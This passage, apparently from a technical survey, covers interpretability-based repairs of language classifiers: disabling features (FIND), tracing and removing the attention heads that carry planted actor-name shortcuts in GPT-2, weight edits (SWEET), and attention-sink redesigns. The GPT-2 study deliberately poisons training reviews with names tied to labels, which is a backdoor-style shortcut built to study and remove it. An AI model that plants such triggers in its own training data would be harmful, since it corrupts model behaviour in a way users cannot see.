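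A newer result is more encouraging, but it comes from a toy task. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared two four-layer transformers, with one head per layer, that both learned to add two-digit numbers correctly. The ordinary one spread its attention widely, while the sparse one first attended to the digits it had to add, then to the carried digit only when there was one. A reader can check this pattern because the correct procedure for addition is known and each digit has a clear role. Sentiment classification can't be checked this way, so a short list of attended words could look convincing and still be wrong.

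### Letting people switch off learned features

A developer can also look for faulty parts of a trained classifier and disable them. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) did this with convolutional networks that summarise each text in 30 numbers, called features. Each feature responds to certain sequences of two, three or four words. An attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation identified those sequences in the training texts, and a word cloud for each feature showed them, with larger text for stronger responses. *FIND* doesn't use attention weights, and people judge what the classifier learned overall rather than its individual errors.

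The procedure has four steps:

1. Make a word cloud for each feature.
2. Ask ten crowdworkers which label the words suggest, or whether they could go with either.
3. Disable the feature if the majority's answer differs from the label that the feature supports in the classifier.
4. Retrain only the output layer on the original data.

Disabling a feature means multiplying its output weights by 0, through a mask $Q$:

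$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)f + b\big)$$

Here $f$ holds the features, $W$ and $b$ are the weights and constants of the output layer, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Because the mask stays in place, retraining can't restore the connection.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues first ran a feasibility study to check whether people could judge the features. Crowdworkers rated word clouds from classifiers trained on only 500 Yelp reviews or 100 Amazon product reviews, and the researchers split the features into three groups of ten by average rating. Disabling the best-rated group lowered F1 far more than disabling the worst-rated group. Disabling the worst-rated group raised F1 slightly on Yelp but lowered it slightly on Amazon, so even poorly rated features can contain useful evidence.

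The experiment most relevant to the Spielberg case used newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism. The word clouds for atheism included names such as "Keith", "Gregg" and "Schneider", presumably because certain people posted often. On average, 14 of the 30 features were removed based on crowdworkers' answers. F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the same source but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion, where those names didn't help. For a classifier meant for other sources, that is a real reduction in errors. Removing 14 features at random for comparison would show how much of the improvement depended on human judgement. Classifiers trained on clothing reviews improved less on other reviews, because most of their features were already relevant to the task.

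The method had mixed results on gender bias. After crowdworkers chose which features to disable, a classifier that distinguished surgeons from nurses had more similar error rates for men and women. A measure of unequal false positive rates fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the corresponding measure for false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149. In abusive language detection, the crowdworkers' choices made the bias worse. They kept many features that responded to phrases that were both abusive and related to gender, such as "these girls are terrible". When one annotator disabled every feature with gendered words (18 of 30 on average), bias fell on most measures, but F1 dropped by 4% on the original dataset and 1% on a second one.

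Disabling a mixed feature, such as one that responds to both "Spielberg" and "masterly", removes its response to both words. The approach was also less promising for LSTMs, whose features are harder to summarise in word clouds. BERT-base has 768 features before its output layer, which would take people a long time to inspect, so Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest disabling attention heads instead.

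### Disabling the heads that carry a name

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested that idea on a case very close to the Spielberg sentence. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small generative model, to classify short excerpts from IMDb reviews. They inserted an actor's name into about 0.3% of the training reviews, using one actor only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The table gives accuracy on test reviews, averaged over four training runs.

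| Correct label | Actor tied to "positive" | Original actor | Actor tied to "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

A name in so few training texts caused errors in two-thirds of the negative reviews that mentioned the "positive" actor. A misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 points even when each name appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and matched its label only 80% of the time.

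Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find the parts of the network that carried this effect. They ran a review once with the shortcut name and once with a neutral name of the same length, and stored each head's output from the second run. They then repeated the first run with one head's output replaced by its stored version. If the label scores shifted strongly towards those for the neutral name, that head carried much of the shortcut name's influence.

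One head in the last layer had the largest effect, and two in the layer before it had smaller ones. The head with the largest effect also gave more attention to the shortcut names than to random names, so high attention did accompany influence here. Attention was only part of the mechanism, because an early layer that processes each token separately had turned the name into information about the label, which the heads then moved to the last token.

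Eshuijs and colleagues checked the account by inserting only these components' outputs while the model processed reviews with a neutral name. For positive reviews, accuracy was 83.1% with the neutral name and 63.5% with the "negative" actor. Inserting the outputs lowered it from 83.1% to 72.1%, a little over half of the full effect, so other parts of the model must produce the rest. They report that disabling the shortcut-related heads significantly reduced the names' effect while barely affecting other aspects of classification.

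This is good evidence that tracing a name's influence to particular attention heads can lead to a repair. It is also an easy case, because the researchers planted the shortcut and could compare the name with neutral ones. A developer who starts from an ordinary error must first establish that the name influenced the model. Even then, removing heads may achieve little if other heads can perform the same function, as Bouger and colleagues suspected of their prompt-injection classifier.

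Removing only the heads that attend strongly to a name can also miss many of the heads that contribute most to its effect on the output. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) lists the 20 heads whose removal most reduced the difference that names made to a model's output. Four of them put more than half of their attention on the name at the position examined, but the other 16 put less than 2.5% there.

### Editing weights after comparing paired inputs

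Removing a head discards everything it does, whereas a weight edit can remove just the part of its output that points in an unwanted direction. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, applied such edits to generative models that solve mathematics problems step by step. These models are not text classifiers, but here too, irrelevant words in the input cause the errors.

SWEET starts from up to 20 pairs of problems. Each pair consists of a problem that the model solves and the same problem with an irrelevant condition, which makes the model fail. Fu and colleagues compare the model's internal vectors for the two versions in two ways. One comparison replays the same written reasoning under both prompts and uses the positions where the predicted next token changes most. The other averages over each complete response. Each comparison yields a direction $d$ of length 1 in every layer, and the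 edit removes it from the output weights $W$ of selected components:

$$W' = (I - d\,d^\top)\,W$$

If $d$ is $(1, 0)$, a component that output $(3, 2)$ before the edit outputs $(0, 2)$ after it. The edit requires no training. Fu and colleagues applied it only to components that contribute positively along $d$. They used the direction from complete responses to edit attention heads and the direction from individual positions to edit neurons, the units in the layers that process each token separately.

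The table shows accuracy averaged over five models and five sets of problems. The last row shows a simple alternative that Fu and colleagues also tested, which cuts off the reasoning after 4,096 tokens and asks for an answer.

| Change | With irrelevant condition | Original problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 65.2 |
| Edited heads | 61.1 | 67.9 |
| Edited neurons | 63.5 | 65.3 |
| Edited heads and neurons | 65.5 | 67.2 |
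| Reasoning cut off, no edit | 62.4 | 65.3 |

SWEET corrected many errors and, on average, avoided the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs that many other repairs cause. However, for one of the five models, Qwen3-4B, accuracy on the original problems fell from 76.7% to 74.0%. The last row also shows that stopping the models early, without finding any faulty component, achieved about three-quarters of the gain on altered problems. The models often reasoned for too long when given an irrelevant condition.

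Fu and colleagues used attention to check their interpretation, not to choose what to edit. At the positions where the first direction was most active, the models attended to the irrelevant condition 1.6 to 3.5 times as much as they did at control positions equally far into the same response. For the rest of the problem, the ratio stayed between 0.92 and 1.06, so the extra attention was specific to the added words. Fu and colleagues removed this direction from neurons, so the repair took place in a different part of the network from the extra attention.

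The number of edited heads matters too. Fu and colleagues tuned an earlier method, ThinkEdit, on problems outside the final test. Average accuracy rose from 77.3% without an edit to 81.5% after editing 5% of the heads, but fell to 64.7% after editing all of them. They tested only irrelevant conditions in mathematics, so it is unknown whether 20 pairs of film reviews, with and without a misleading name, would be enough to repair a sentiment classifier.

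### Designs that avoid attention sinks

Researchers have changed the attention mechanism because of attention sinks, tokens that receive large weights but contribute little. Sparsemax doesn't remove the need for sinks, because its weights still have to sum to 1.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the softmax and adds a gate after it. With $y_i$ for a head's output at token $i$, the new output is

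$$y_i' = g_i \odot y_i$$

The gate $g_i$ depends on the token being updated, and its entries can be close to 0. Suppose a head has no useful information to add to the token "of". Without a gate, it can keep its output small by putting 0.95 of its weight on a token with a short value vector. A gate of 0.01 makes the output small wherever the weight falls, so the head no longer needs a sink.

In models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, this gate removed the sinks in both ordinary designs and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Gating also consistently improved performance, but removing the sinks may not be why. The paper attributes the improvement to two properties of the gate. It adds a non-linear step between two linear maps that would otherwise act as one, which lets a head compute more kinds of function, and it sets much of the output close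 to 0.

Other designs drop the requirement that the weights sum to 1. Adding 1 to the softmax's denominator is enough:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{1 + \sum_{k=1}^{T}\exp(e_k)}$$

If ten tokens all have a score of −4, an ordinary softmax gives each of them 0.10. With the extra 1 in the denominator, each gets about 0.015 and the row sums to 0.15. A low total indicates that all the tokens scored low for that head, which an ordinary heatmap can't show.

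Without sinks, a heatmap would no longer show most of its weight on a separator or the first token. But a gate adds a new way to misread the heatmap, because a weight of 0.9 on "Spielberg" has little effect if the gate multiplies the head's output by 0.01. Any word score should therefore include the gate as well as the attention weight and the value vector. The experiments with gated attention don't measure whether heatmaps became more faithful.

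These redesigns were responses to a general pattern in how models distribute attention, not to particular words in misclassified texts. Tutek and Šnajder, and Chrysostomou and Aletras, likewise responded to general criticism of attention as an explanation. The closest examples of word-level evidence leading to a structural change are the names in the newsgroup classifiers and the actors in GPT-2. In both cases, the researchers disabled parts of an existing network without changing its design.

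A new attention formula affects every word in every text, and a large model has to be retrained to use it. An error caused by "Spielberg" doesn't justify such a change when a few dozen balanced reviews might fix it. A redesign would be more reasonable if a classifier kept mishandling reversals with many different adjectives, names and conjunctions, even after training on varied examples of them. The developer would still need to train the old and new designs on the same data and compare their errors on reversals that neither had seen.
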